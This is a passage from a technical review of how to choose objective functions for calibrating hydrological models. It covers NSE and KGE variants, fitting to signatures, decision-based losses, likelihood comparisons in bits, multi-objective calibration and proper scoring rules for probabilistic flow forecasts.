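The main results come from the same ten years used to fit the models. Wagener and colleagues reasoned that an objective that can't reproduce a signature in the fitting period is unlikely to reproduce it in another. They repeated the central analysis on an earlier period, mostly 1993 to 2003, and found larger errors but a similar ranking of the objectives.

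Two critics raised stronger objections in the open review of the preprint by Wagener and colleagues. The hydrologist Keith Beven found it "somewhat depressing" that, after decades of research on uncertainty in data, models and parameters, some studies still largely ignore its effects. The preprint used only the best parameter set from each calibration, but Beven pointed out that errors in the flow data shift the optimum and that many other sets fit nearly as well. The published version keeps 500 sets, and keeping 25 or 100 gave comparable results. This answers part of the objection, but the best sets from five searches may lie close together, and the effect of errors in the data remains untested. Beven also wanted modellers to reject bad models instead of accepting whatever the optimiser returns. Wagener and colleagues replied that they had already used benchmarks to reject 48 per cent of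 the preprint's runs.

An anonymous referee asked something more practical: if a hydrologist wants the signatures to be right, why not optimise the signatures themselves?

### Fitting to floods in 492 American catchments

American and German hydrologists had already tried this for floods. They calibrated two detailed models, VIC and mHM, on 492 catchments in the United States with five objectives. These were the NSE, three versions of the KGE with the variability term weighted by 1, 2 or 5, and the error in the average annual peak, which is the mean of each year's highest daily flow.

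In years not used for fitting, models fitted with the NSE gave the worst estimates of the annual peaks. Switching to the ordinary KGE improved the median estimate by about 5 per cent in VIC and 10 per cent in mHM, and improved the estimates in more than 85 per cent of the catchments. The KGE fits had an NSE 3 to 10 per cent lower. Their median variability ratio was 0.83 for VIC and 0.94 for mHM, so the simulated flows still varied too little. Giving the variability more weight brought VIC's ratio closer to 1, but the mean flow became too high and the correlation fell.

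The objective aimed at the annual peaks estimated them best, but its fits were worse than the others on mean, variability and correlation. It also did not generally improve estimates of the volume of water carried at high flows, the top fifth of the record, even though annual peaks and high flows are closely related. The errors varied more between catchments in the test years than in the calibration years, which suggests that the optimiser had fitted chance features of the calibration data.

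Flood engineers usually need the size of a rare flood, such as the 20-year flood, which a river exceeds in one year out of 20. Both models underestimated the 20-year flood whichever objective they were fitted to, and the shortfall was larger for rarer floods. When mHM was fitted to the annual peaks, its average peak was typically within 5 per cent of the observed average, but its 20-year flood was almost 20 per cent too low.

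Suppose a river's annual peaks are 50, 100 and 150, and a model gives 90, 100 and 110. The model's average is exactly right, so it scores perfectly on the objective, but its largest flood is 27 per cent too low. The objective doesn't measure how much the peaks vary from year to year, and the size of a rare flood depends heavily on that variation.

### Targets for ecologists in Tennessee

Ecologists often need several features of a flow record at once, because fish respond to droughts, floods and their timing. In *Streamflow characteristics from modeled runoff time series*, Pool, Vis and colleagues (2017) chose 13 features that earlier research had linked to fish diversity in the Tennessee River basin. They calibrated HBV, a 16-parameter model, on 25 catchments there. For each catchment, they fitted the model to one period of about 12 years and tested it on another, then swapped the periods.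 They ran 100 parameter searches for each fit.

They tried the NSE, each characteristic alone, and each characteristic averaged with the NSE. They also tried combining four characteristics (mean flow, the rate at which flow recedes, the share of baseflow and the frequency of moderate floods), with and without the NSE.

A model fitted to one characteristic reproduced it almost perfectly, with an error of at most half a per cent of the range that random parameter values could produce. Errors were much larger in the period not used for fitting, though for most characteristics, fitting to the characteristic itself still worked better than fitting to the NSE.

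The highest October flow was the exception. Models fitted to it did worse on it in the test period than models fitted with any other type of objective. The target is a single number, the average of about a dozen October maxima, and a model with 16 parameters can match it in many ways, most of which have little to do with how the catchment works. The recession rate held up much better because every falling stretch of the record contributes to it. Before fitting to a signature, a modeller can therefore roughly check its suitability by counting the days or events that enter its calculation.

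A model fitted to one characteristic generally did badly on the other 12 and had a poor NSE. Fitting to the average of the characteristic and the NSE avoided most of these losses. The NSE was about as high as in a fit to the NSE alone, and the targeted characteristic was still reproduced better. Combining four characteristics with the NSE was less useful. It lowered the median error a little, but fitting to the NSE alone did as well or slightly better on most characteristics outside the combination. Pool and colleagues found this surprising, because the four covered high flows, baseflow, recession and volume.

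The calibrated models tended to underestimate high flows and overestimate low flows. Changing the objective reduced this tendency but never eliminated it.

### Forecasting a season's water in the Andes

Cities and farms in central Chile rely on snowmelt in the dry season, so water managers want to know in September how much water will come down by the end of March. The daily pattern matters less. In *Towards robust seasonal streamflow forecasts in mountainous catchments*, Araya, Mendoza and colleagues (2023) tested 12 calibration objectives for this purpose with three models on 22 mountain rivers. Four were designed for the season, including one that measures only the error in the September-to-March volume.

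For each of 33 years, they ran the fitted model with the real weather up to the forecast date, and from then on with the weather of each of the other 32 years. They compared the 32 resulting volumes with the observed one, and repeated this for five forecast dates and five measures of forecast quality.

The seasonal objectives had the highest median in 57 of the 75 combinations of model, date and measure. The objective hardly affected forecast skill in May and June, when most of the snow had yet to fall, but it made a clear difference from July onwards. Nineteen of the 33 years had also been used for fitting, but in a check on one model, the seasonal volume objective was still the best in the other 14.

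The same objective gave the least accurate signatures of the five objectives that Araya and colleagues examined closely. On the Maipo River in Chile, the three models fitted with it had a KGE between −0.27 and 0.40 for daily flows, while one of them reached 0.68 when fitted with another objective. A model that releases the meltwater in October instead of December still gets the seasonal volume right, because the early surplus cancels the later shortage. The timing error doesn't matter to a forecaster who needs only the volume, but it makes the model unsuitable for flood warnings.

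The best compromise was the sum of the KGE on plain flows and the NSE on their logarithms. It lost about 5 per cent of the September forecast skill and gave much more realistic flows. The split KGE had the smallest signature errors outside the calibration years but lost 10 to 26 per cent of the skill, depending on the model.

The Chilean results also give reason for caution about high flows. In one model, a modified KGE had the smallest error in the volume of the highest 2 per cent of flows over the calibration years, with a median of 4.7 per cent. In the test years its median error was 38.7 per cent, among the worst. This was a harsh test, because seven of those years fell in a drought without precedent in the record. Still, an objective that does well in calibration may not do well in a different climate, even though the ranking held up on the ten rivers of Wagener and colleagues.

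The three experiments favour a targeted objective when the user needs one quantity and many days or events contribute to it. Adding a general score preserves the fit to the rest of the record but makes the fit to the target slightly worse. If the user needs many quantities, or doesn't yet know which ones, a general objective does about as well as a collection of targeted ones.

### Objectives and their effects

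The table compares each objective with the alternatives hydrologists tested alongside it. "Strong" evidence means that results from large samples of rivers match the arithmetic, "moderate" means one well-designed experiment, and "limited" means an unclear or conflicting result.

| Objective | Tends to reproduce | Tends to miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSE or MSE | Storm runoff; fair on many other signatures | Annual peaks, high flows and overall variability, all too low | Strong for peaks and variability (492 US and 49 Austrian catchments); moderate for the rest |
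| KGE | Total volume, high flows, overall variability | Low flows and baseflow; rare floods still too low | Strong for the gain over the NSE on peaks and variability; moderate for low flows (Wagener and colleagues) |
| NSE on logarithms | 5th percentile of flow | Total volume, high flows, flashiness | Strong for the low volume, which the arithmetic predicts and 47 models show; moderate for the rest |
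| KGE on the power 0.2 | Size and frequency of low flows | Total volume, high flows, flashiness | Moderate (47 models, ten rivers) |
| Non-parametric KGE | Total volume, storm runoff, baseflow | Low flows and flashiness; high flows less accurate than with the KGE | Moderate (47 models, ten rivers) |
| Diagnostic efficiency | Low flows, baseflow recession | Total volume, high flows | Moderate (47 models, ten rivers) |
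| Split KGE | Flashiness | Seasonal forecasts | Limited: small signature errors in Chile, unremarkable on the ten rivers |
| SHE | Much the same signatures as the KGE | Consistency, since errors vary widely | Limited (47 models, ten rivers) |
| Average annual peak | Average annual peak | Rare floods, mean flow, variability, correlation | Strong (492 US catchments, two models) |
| One signature alone | That signature, if many days or events enter it | Most other signatures | Moderate (Pool and colleagues: 25 catchments, one model) |
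| One signature plus the NSE | That signature and the general course of the flow | Little more than a fit on the NSE misses | Moderate (same experiment) |
| Seasonal volume | Forecasts of the season's total | Daily flows and most signatures | Moderate (Araya and colleagues: 22 rivers, three models) |
| KGE plus NSE on logarithms | Low and middling flows, with good seasonal forecasts | A little of the skill of the seasonal objective | Moderate (same experiment) |

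## Choosing an objective by use, by error distribution or by a combined score

Wagener and colleagues note that most modelling guidelines advise matching the objective to the purpose of the study but don't explain how. A modeller can choose an objective based on the decision the predictions will inform, the pattern of the model's errors, or a list of qualities the predictions should combine.

### Starting from the decision

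Suppose a company must order tomorrow's water today, and demand follows the artificial example with *x* = 0. Each unit it lacks costs 3, and each unit left over costs 1. Ordering slightly more saves 3 per extra unit if demand exceeds the order and wastes 1 if it doesn't. The company should therefore raise the order until the chance of running short falls to one in four, which happens at the 75th percentile of demand. In general, the best percentile is the unit cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the two unit costs.

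| Order | Amount | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1.62 |
| Mean | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| 75th percentile | 1.61 | 1.35 |

Ordering the median costs 20 per cent more than necessary, even if the model predicts the median perfectly. The right objective here assigns a penalty of 3 to each unit of underprediction and 1 to each unit of overprediction. The score then equals the company's average cost, so a model with a better score saves the company money, which a better MSE or KGE does not guarantee.

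To choose an objective by use, the modeller writes down the decision, the loss from an error in each direction and the period over which errors add up. If the loss grows in proportion to the error, the target is a percentile. If the user adds up predictions, the target is the mean. Some losses can't be expressed as an average of daily errors. For example, a reservoir runs dry after weeks of low inflow, so the loss from one day's error depends on the days around it. The modeller can run the reservoir calculation on the predicted flows and compare the shortages with those from the observed flows, though a record with only two or three shortages gives the optimiser little information.

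Many models are used for more than one decision. The European Commission's river model LISFLOOD supplies flood forecasts and drought indicators for Europe and the world (Grimaldi, Salamon and colleagues, 2026, *A multi-purpose modelling framework for improved prediction of hydrological extremes*), and its developers can't list every user's costs. Costs also change. If a shortage came to cost the water company 9 instead of 3, the company would have to recalibrate its model to predict the 90th percentile.

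### Turning an objective into a likelihood

In *How to select an objective function using information theory*, Hodson, Over and colleagues (2024) propose that when a model has many uses or no specific one, its objective should be the one that best describes its errors. Their method treats each objective as an assumption about how the errors are distributed.

A likelihood is the probability density that an assumed distribution gives to the observations. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the logarithm of the likelihood is

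−*n* ln *σ* − (*n*/2) ln 2π − Σ (*y* − *z*)² / (2*σ*²)

The predictions appear only in the last term, so the parameters with the lowest squared error have the highest likelihood. Absolute error corresponds in the same way to the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails:

−*n* ln 2*b* − Σ |*y* − *z*| / *b*

Here *b* is the average absolute error. To compare objectives, the modeller divides the negative log-likelihood by *n* ln 2, which gives a score in bits per observation. Lower is better, and an objective that scores one bit lower gives each observation, on average, twice the density.

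Objectives on a transformed scale need an extra term. Squared log error assumes a normal distribution for ln *y*, so its density is per unit of ln *y*. A step of 0.01 in the logarithm covers about 1 cubic metre per second at a flow of 100 but only 0.01 at a flow of 1. Dividing the density by *y* converts it to the original units:

log-likelihood of *y* = log-likelihood of ln *y* + Σ ln(1/*y*)

For any other transformation *g*, the extra term is the sum of ln |*g*′(*y*)| over the observations. The table uses Model A of the five-day river to show why this term matters.

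| Objective | Bits, flow in cubic metres per second | Bits, flow in litres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.05 | 13.01 |
| Squared log error without the extra term | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Squared log error with the extra term | 2.36 | 12.32 |

An analyst who left out the term could make the log objective look ten bits better by switching to litres, but when the term is included, the log objective leads by 0.69 bits in either unit.

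### Ten objectives on 14 million daily flows

Hodson and colleagues tested ten objectives on about 14 million daily flows from 1,385 gauges in the United States. Their model takes the flow at a nearby gauge on the same day and multiplies it by the ratio of the two catchment areas. It has nothing to calibrate, so the predictions were the same for all ten objectives.

| Objective | Bits per observation |
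|---|---|
| Squared percentage error | 23.54 |
| Largest single error | 18.17 |
| MSE | 11.62 |
| NSE, scaled separately for each gauge | 11.20 |
| Absolute error | 9.49 |
| Squared log error | 7.47 |
| Absolute error of square roots | 7.34 |
| Squared log error, zero-inflated | 7.18 |
| Absolute log error | 7.04 |
| Absolute log error, zero-inflated | 6.95 |

The zero-inflated versions add a separate probability for days without flow. The best-scoring objective needs 4.67 fewer bits per observation than the MSE, so it gives a typical observation about 25 times the density. Hydrological models usually make larger errors at larger flows, and a log scale describes such errors better. Differences in river size explain little of the gap, because dividing each gauge's errors by the standard deviation of its flows saved only 0.42 bits.

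Some of the finer comparisons are weaker. Hodson and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of zero-inflated against ordinary objectives can change with the units, so the last two rows are best read as a tie. The figure of 23.54 for percentage error is doubtful because their printed formula has a slope of 1/*y*², whereas the change of variables gives *z*/*y*². They also conclude from the ratio of 6.95 to 11.62 that at least 40 per cent of what the MSE measures is noise, but that percentage depends on the units. With absolute log error in place of the winner, it would be 39 per cent, falling to 21 per cent in units a thousand times smaller, although the gap in bits would be the same.

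### Recovering the mean afterwards

A log fit predicts the median, but Hodson and colleagues argue that any objective can give the mean, or any other summary, after an adjustment. They also argue that the adjusted figure will be more accurate, because applying a function to the most likely parameters gives the most likely value of that function. After a log fit, for instance, the spread of the log errors gives both the correction factor for the mean and a range for the flow. In the artificial example, the flow lies between a quarter and four times the prediction on 95 per cent of days.

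The case for choosing an objective by error distribution is strong when the assumed distribution is right. Suppose a modeller fits *z* = *e*^(*a* + *x*) to a very long record of independent days from the artificial example. The sampling variance of the fitted *a* is 7.7 times as large with squared error as with a log fit followed by the correction, so the modeller would need almost eight times as many days to get the same precision with squared error. The variance is larger because squared error relies heavily on a few large flows.

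But fitting with QLIKE, the ratio-based measure that is consistent for the mean, gives a sampling variance only 4 per cent larger than the corrected log fit does, and it doesn't require the log errors to be normal. Someone who needs only the mean therefore gains very little from fitting the median first and adjusting it.

The adjustment can be badly wrong if the log errors have fatter tails than the modeller assumes. The table shows the effect of using the correction for normal errors when the log errors follow a Laplace distribution, as the best-scoring objectives in the American test imply they do.

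| Average size of the log error | Correct factor | Factor assuming normal errors | Error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.2% too low |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 4% too low |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 1.90 | 32% too low |

If the average log error is 1 or more, this distribution has no finite mean, so no factor can be correct. Real rivers have finite flows, but the example shows that a distribution can describe most days well and still be useless for estimating the total, which depends on the rare large errors.

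Another limit of the American test is that it shows only which distribution fits the errors of one fixed model. Calibrating the model changes its errors, and they change again with each new objective. In the artificial example, describing the errors of a model that already predicts the true conditional mean takes 2.82 bits per day with squared error and only 1.63 with squared log error. An analyst who refitted the model on logarithms for this reason would replace a correct mean with one 22 per cent too low, unless they also applied the correction.

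The log scale has a mixed record when models are actually refitted. Across the 47 models of Wagener and colleagues, calibrating to the NSE on logarithms gave the largest total error on signatures, but those predictions did not receive the correction that Hodson and colleagues would advise. A modeller who wants to use the method of Hodson and colleagues should therefore calibrate first and compute the bits on years left out of the fit, then refit with the objective that needs the fewest bits and check that it still needs the fewest. The corrected predictions must then match the observed totals.

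### Pareto-optimal fits and the problem of weights

When a model must do several things well, the modeller can combine several scores. *Toward improved calibration of hydrologic models* helped establish this approach by arguing that calibration inherently has several objectives.

Efstratiadis and Koutsoyiannis, in *One decade of multiobjective calibration approaches in hydrological modelling*, define the basic idea, Pareto optimality, which comes from nineteenth-century welfare economics. A set of parameters is Pareto optimal if no other set improves one score without making another worse. We can compare the two models of the five-day river with a third that predicts 2, 2, 3, 4 and 8.

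| | MSE | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 63% |
| Model B | 5 | 8% |
| Model C | 5.8 | 64% |

Model C is worse than A and B on both scores, so there is no reason to choose it. A and B are both Pareto optimal, and the choice between them depends on how much accuracy during the flood is worth giving up for accuracy on the other days.

The simplest way to choose is by a weighted sum of the scores. Even with equal weights, the choice depends on how the analyst scales the scores. Adding the MSE to the relative error gives 4.63 for A and 5.08 for B, so A has the better total. If the analyst first divides the MSE by the variance of the flows, as the NSE does, the sums are 0.82 for A and 0.32 for B, so B has a much better total. Efstratiadis and Koutsoyiannis criticise weighted sums for this subjectivity and because a single total hides the conflict between the scores. A weighted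 sum also cannot find some Pareto-optimal fits, whatever the weights.

A multi-objective search avoids setting weights in advance. It keeps a population of parameter sets, discards those that others beat on every score, and makes new candidates from the rest. The result is a set of Pareto-optimal fits called the Pareto front. In *When are multiobjective calibration trade‐offs in hydrologic models meaningful?*, Kollat, Reed and Wagener (2012) searched with four objectives (peaks, low flows, water balance and flashiness) on 392 American catchments. In *Multi-objective optimization to explore trade-offs*, Stisen, Troldborg and colleagues (2026) used such a search for Denmark's national water model, which simulates groundwater as well as rivers.

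The modeller still has to pick one fit from the front, but can see how much one error grows as another shrinks. If the volume error rises from 2 to 3 per cent while the error in low flows halves, most people will accept the change. However, small differences along the front may be meaningless. *The benefits and trade-offs of multi-variable calibration* (2025), a study of a global water model in the Ganges and Brahmaputra basins, found that the search had overfitted a single series of observations. It recommends allowing for errors in the data when selecting a fit.

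### Does the KGE count variance twice?

The KGE is itself a combined score with equal weights. Hodson and colleagues object that it counts variance twice, once in the correlation and once in the variability ratio. They expect it to do worse than the NSE when measured in bits, but they couldn't test this because they didn't manage to derive a likelihood for it.

If the aim is to describe each day's flow as closely as possible, the objection is fair. In the artificial example, stretching the conditional mean to the observed variance raises the number of bits needed to describe a day's flow under a normal distribution from 2.82 to 2.97. But the KGE serves another aim, reproducing the variance of the observations, as it did in the straight-line fits of Tyralis and Papacharalampous. The variability ratio isn't redundant for this purpose, because stretching the predictions changes it but not the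 correlation. An engineer who counts floods in a simulated record may gladly accept an extra 0.15 bits a day to get the right variance. Hodson and colleagues acknowledge that the KGE addresses a practical problem, since hydrological models tend to vary too little.

### Adding the whole distribution to the KGE

The KGE often leaves low flows inaccurate. In a February 2026 preprint, *Improving low and high flow simulations at once*, Ficchì, Bavera and colleagues add a fourth part to correct this. They call the result the Joint Divergence Kling-Gupta Efficiency (JDKGE):

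JDKGE = 1 − √[(*r* − 1)² + (*α* − 1)² + (*β* − 1)² + JSD²]

Here *α* compares the standard deviations after dividing each by its mean. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. To compute it, the modeller takes logarithms of the flows, divides their range into 25 to 100 equal bins, and finds the share of observed days, *p*, and of predicted days, *q*, in each bin. With *m* as the average of *p* and *q*,

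JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. If two bins hold 60 and 40 per cent of the observed days but 40 and 60 per cent of the predicted ones, the JSD is 0.03. The JSD doesn't depend on the order of the days. A model that predicts every flow on the wrong date can still score a perfect 0, so the correlation is needed to measure timing.

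Ficchì and colleagues calibrated GR6J on 240 French catchments with the JDKGE and five other objectives. The JDKGE reproduced the volume of low flows best. The NSE on logarithms came close but did much worse on high flows. Calibrating with the JDKGE instead of the modified KGE changed the modified KGE score by less than 0.01 in about two thirds of the catchments and lowered it by more than that in a third. The simulation of high flows stayed much the same in 79 per cent of the catchments, improved clearly in 13 per cent and got slightly worse in 8 per cent. The simulation of low flows also improved on 45 catchments around the world, in both GR6J and LISFLOOD.

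Ficchì and colleagues also searched for the Pareto front between the modified KGE and the JSD. Along the front, fits with almost the same KGE had very different low flows. In the three rivers they show in detail, the JDKGE fit lay either near the bend of the front, where the JSD has already improved a lot and the KGE has barely fallen, or halfway between that bend and the best KGE. The JDKGE therefore gives a reasonable compromise without a full search, which would take too long for LISFLOOD. If the JSD stays above 0.1 after calibration, they recommend going back to the KGE, because the model probably can't reproduce the low flows without fitting the other flows worse.

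In the open review of *Improving low and high flow simulations at once*, an anonymous referee found the design rather ad hoc and asked why the fourth part should have the same weight as the others. Equal weight means that a JSD of 0.1 lowers the score as much as a 10 per cent error in the mean, and there is no hydrological reason to treat the two as equally serious. The referee also pointed out that the JDKGE uses both plain and logged flows, while each of the measures it was compared with uses only one. The improvement might therefore come entirely from the logarithm rather than the divergence.

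Ficchi and Bavera (2026), in *Response to the reviews*, say that early tests showed a benefit from both, and they promise a systematic comparison. They confirm that all the published results come from the calibration data, and add that they tried more than 30 formulas before choosing this one. When researchers pick the best of 30 formulas on the same data, part of its lead is usually luck, so results on unseen years matter more than usual here. Ficchi and Bavera report that preliminary tests on unseen years didn't change their conclusions.

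Grimaldi and colleagues have already used the new function to calibrate the versions of the European and global flood systems planned for release in 2026, with flow records from 2,318 and 5,230 gauges respectively. The median modified KGE rose by 0.08 in Europe and 0.21 worldwide. The new versions also have better weather data, revised river physics and many more gauges, so nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the objective.

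In *Combining uncertainty quantification and entropy-inspired concepts into a single objective function*, Pizarro, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2025) use a different combined score, which divides a measure of the uncertainty around the predictions by the information that predictions and observations share. On 99 Chilean catchments, they found that it gave more consistent and reliable results than the KGE.

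### A procedure and a worked choice

The three approaches suit different situations, and a modeller can work through them in order:

1. List the uses, and for each one the number that the user will take from the predictions.
2. If there is one use and its costs are known, choose the error measure that matches those costs.
3. If there are several uses whose results don't have to agree with one another, calibrate the model separately for each.
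4. If one set of parameters must serve them all, set a tolerance for each error, try two or three combined scores, and use a multi-objective search if the model runs fast enough.
5. If the uses are unknown, choose the objective that needs the fewest bits, and give users the error distribution along with the predictions.
6. Compare the candidates on years left out of the fit, in the units that the user cares about.

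Suppose reservoir planners need to know the average yearly inflow and the number of days the river falls below a legal minimum. In the artificial example, this minimum is 0.28, the 10th percentile of the flow.

| Prediction | Error in the yearly volume | Days a year below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | – | 37 |
| Conditional mean (squared error or QLIKE) | None | 6 |
| Conditional median (log fit) | 22% too low | 13 |
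| Log fit with the correction factor | None | 6 |
| Stretched conditional mean (linear KGE fit) | None | 93 |
| Curved stretch | None | 37 |

Correcting the log fit gets the volume right but removes half of the low-flow days it had predicted. The linear KGE fit also gets the volume right, but it predicts two and a half times as many low-flow days as there were, many of them with impossible negative flows. Only the curved stretch gives the planners both the right volume and the right number of low-flow days, because it matches the whole distribution.

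A river model has no setting for a curved stretch, so the planners need an objective that rewards both the right mean and the right distribution of low flows. The JDKGE is one candidate. Another is the average of the KGE on flows and the KGE on their reciprocals, which met all the low-flow criteria in *Which objective function to calibrate rainfall–runoff models for low-flow index simulations?* (Garcia, Folton and Oudin, 2017), while the KGE on a transformed flow alone did not. A third is the sum of the KGE and the NSE on logarithms, which was the best compromise in the Chilean forecasts.

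With 25 years of data, the planners could fit the model to 15 years with each candidate objective and test it on the other ten. If they can tolerate a 5 per cent error in volume, they would discard any fit with a larger error and keep the one that is most accurate on low-flow days. The ten test years should include a drought, because Garcia and colleagues found that robustness depended on climate variability, not on the objective.

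An operator who decides each morning how much water to release should use a model calibrated separately on squared error or QLIKE, because predictions that match the whole distribution are less accurate on individual days.

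## Predicting a distribution instead of one value

The planners and the operator in the last example needed separate models because each model gave only one number a day. A model can instead predict the whole conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each flow that remains possible that day. Each user then takes a different number from the same forecast. The table shows some of these numbers for the artificial example on a day when *x* = 0.

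| What the user wants | What to take from the distribution | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Water to add to a yearly total | Mean | 1.28 |
| A figure as likely to be too high as too low | Median | 1 |
| Tomorrow's order, if a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus | 75th percentile | 1.61 |
| Risk of falling below the legal minimum | Probability of a flow below 0.28 | 3.6% |
| Risk of a flood | Probability of a flow above 5 | 1.1% |

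Over a year, the daily means add up to the correct volume of water, and the daily probabilities of a flow below the minimum add up to the correct number of days, 37. The planners therefore no longer have to accept an error in one total to get the other right.

### Scoring a whole distribution

To fit such a model, the modeller needs a score for distributions. A scoring rule gives a number *S*(*F*, *y*) to a predicted distribution *F* once the outcome *y* is known, with lower numbers for better forecasts. It is proper if, when the outcomes follow the distribution *G*,

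E[*S*(*G*, *y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*F*, *y*)]

for every *F*, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by predicting anything other than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other distribution has a worse expected score. This is the condition for a consistent error measure, applied to the whole distribution instead of one summary.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that squared error is a proper scoring rule when applied to the mean of the predicted distribution. It isn't strictly proper, because two distributions with the same mean get the same score even if their spreads differ. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove that minimising the average of a strictly proper score recovers the true conditional distribution for almost every input value, given unlimited data and a model that can represent that distribution.

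The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome. It is the negative log-likelihood that Hodson and colleagues used to compare objectives in bits. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) looks at every possible threshold *z*:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the predicted probability of a flow no higher than *z*, and 1(*y* ≤ *z*) is 1 if the flow stayed at or below *z* and 0 if it didn't. An equivalent formula uses two independent draws, *X* and *X*′, from the predicted distribution:

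CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. In the artificial example, predicting the conditional median gives an average CRPS of 0.86, and predicting the true conditional distribution gives 0.63.

This example compares the two scores on forecasts of a rare flood. Tomorrow's flow will be 1, 2 or 10, with true probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, and a flow of 10 is the flood. Four forecasters all give the flow of 1 a probability of 50 per cent but give the flood different probabilities. Suppose the flood happens. The first forecaster, who has the true probabilities, gave the flow a 50 per cent chance of staying below any threshold between 1 and 2, and a 90 per cent chance for any threshold between 2 and 10. The CRPS of this forecast is therefore 0.5² × 1 + 0.9² × 8 = 6.73. The log scores in the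 table are in bits.

| Probability given to a flow of 10 | Log score if the flow is 10 | Average log score | CRPS if the flow is 10 | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.36 | 6.73 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 1.58 | 8.09 | 1.03 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 1.90 | 8.23 | 1.05 |
| 0% | Infinite | Infinite | 8.25 | 1.05 |

Both averages are lowest for the true distribution, but the log score is far more sensitive to the tail. Its penalty is infinite for the forecaster who called the flood impossible, while the CRPS is almost the same for that forecast as for one that gave the flood a 1 in 100 chance. This sensitivity also makes the log score vulnerable to bad data, since one misread gauge can add a huge penalty. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) finds the CRPS less sensitive to outliers when the forecasts are normal distributions, though not for every kind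 of distribution.

The CRPS has the units of the flow and still gives more weight to days when the flow is high and uncertain. In the artificial example, even a perfect forecaster has an average CRPS of 1.22 on days when *x* is at its 90th percentile and 0.20 when *x* is at its 10th. An imperfect model fitted with the CRPS will therefore tend to give up accuracy on dry days for accuracy on wet ones, as with squared error, though less strongly. Taking logarithms of the flow first can also change which of two forecasts has the better CRPS. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), smooth transformations don't change which forecast has the better log score. They add a term that depends only on the observation, so every forecast's score changes by the same amount.

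### Random draws in the running example

Some users can't work with daily probabilities. An engineer running a reservoir simulation needs a series of flows, and can get one by drawing a random value from each day's conditional distribution.

| Series | Mean | Variability ratio | Skewness | Correlation | MSE | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1.65 | 1 | 6.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
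| Conditional mean | 1.65 | 0.61 | 2.9 | 0.61 | 2.91 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Average of ten draws | 1.65 | 0.66 | 3.3 | 0.57 | 3.20 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| One random draw | 1.65 | 1 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 5.81 | −0.24 | 0.38 |

The draws have the same mean, variance and skewness as the observations. Stretching the conditional mean in a straight line had restored the variance but left the skewness at 2.9. The price of the draws is an MSE twice as high. On a given day, the draw *z* and the outcome *y* are independent and have the same mean and variance, so

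E[(*z* − *y*)²] = variance of *z* + variance of *y* = 2 × variance of *y*

and predicting the mean would have cost only one of these variances. The correlation falls from 0.61 to its square, 0.38.

The draws score worse on NSE than always predicting the average, even though the model's predicted distribution is exactly right. The drawn series contains the right number of floods, but mostly on the wrong days. When the observed flow exceeds 10, the draw does so only about 13 per cent of the time. Averaging many draws lowers the MSE again but removes the variability they had restored, so an engineer should run the reservoir simulation on each series separately and then average the results.

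Drawing each day's value separately also treats the errors on successive days as unrelated. On a real river they usually persist, because a model that underestimates the water in the soil today will probably do so again tomorrow. If each day's error has a standard deviation of 1, the error in a week's total has a standard deviation of 2.6 when the days are independent and 7 when the same error lasts all week. A reservoir simulation based on independent draws would underestimate the risk of a long shortage, even if every daily distribution were right.

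### Accuracy and realism in repaired images

Programs that sharpen or repair images have to make the same choice. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli measure realism by how well the best possible observer could tell a program's output from real images. They prove that when a damaged image could have come from several originals, the lowest attainable error rises or stays the same as the program has to produce more realistic images. This holds for every measure of error, so a measure closer to human vision can reduce the tradeoff but can't remove it.

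A program that restores a damaged image by minimising squared error averages all the originals that could have produced it, and the average of several sharp images is blurred. Blau and Michaeli show this with noisy pictures of handwritten digits. Choosing the single most probable original doesn't solve the problem either. In their test, some originals were blank, and this method returned more blanks as the noise increased.

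They then compared 16 programs that magnify photographs fourfold. None had both the lowest error and the greatest realism. The most realistic programs had a root mean squared error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, which means their MSE was nearly twice as large. One would expect a doubling of the MSE from programs that draw at random from the possible originals.

Random draws have a higher MSE than the curved stretch, which matches the distribution equally well. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) derives the lowest MSE possible for a given degree of realism:

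MSE = lowest MSE + (*P*\* − *P*)²

Here *P* is the distance between the distribution of the predictions and that of the data, measured as the root mean squared difference between matching percentiles, and *P*\* is that distance for the conditional mean. In the artificial example, *P*\* is 0.92, so the formula gives an MSE of 3.75 for a perfect match (*P* = 0), the same as that of the curved stretch. Because the term is squared, the first reductions in *P* raise the MSE only slightly. Averaging the conditional mean and the curved stretch halves the distance and gives an MSE of 3.12, only 7 per cent above the minimum. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) describes the best compromises for images as interpolations of this kind.

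The draws have a larger error, 5.81 instead of 3.75, which is worth accepting when the user needs to know the uncertainty. Repeated draws give the range of possible flows on a day, whereas the curved stretch gives only one value for each *x*.

### Weather models trained on squared error

Squared error also blurs weather maps, because of the double penalty. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares current weather models by training objective and finds too little small-scale variation in those trained on squared error, including Pangu-Weather, Aurora and GraphCast, but not in those trained on probabilistic scores.

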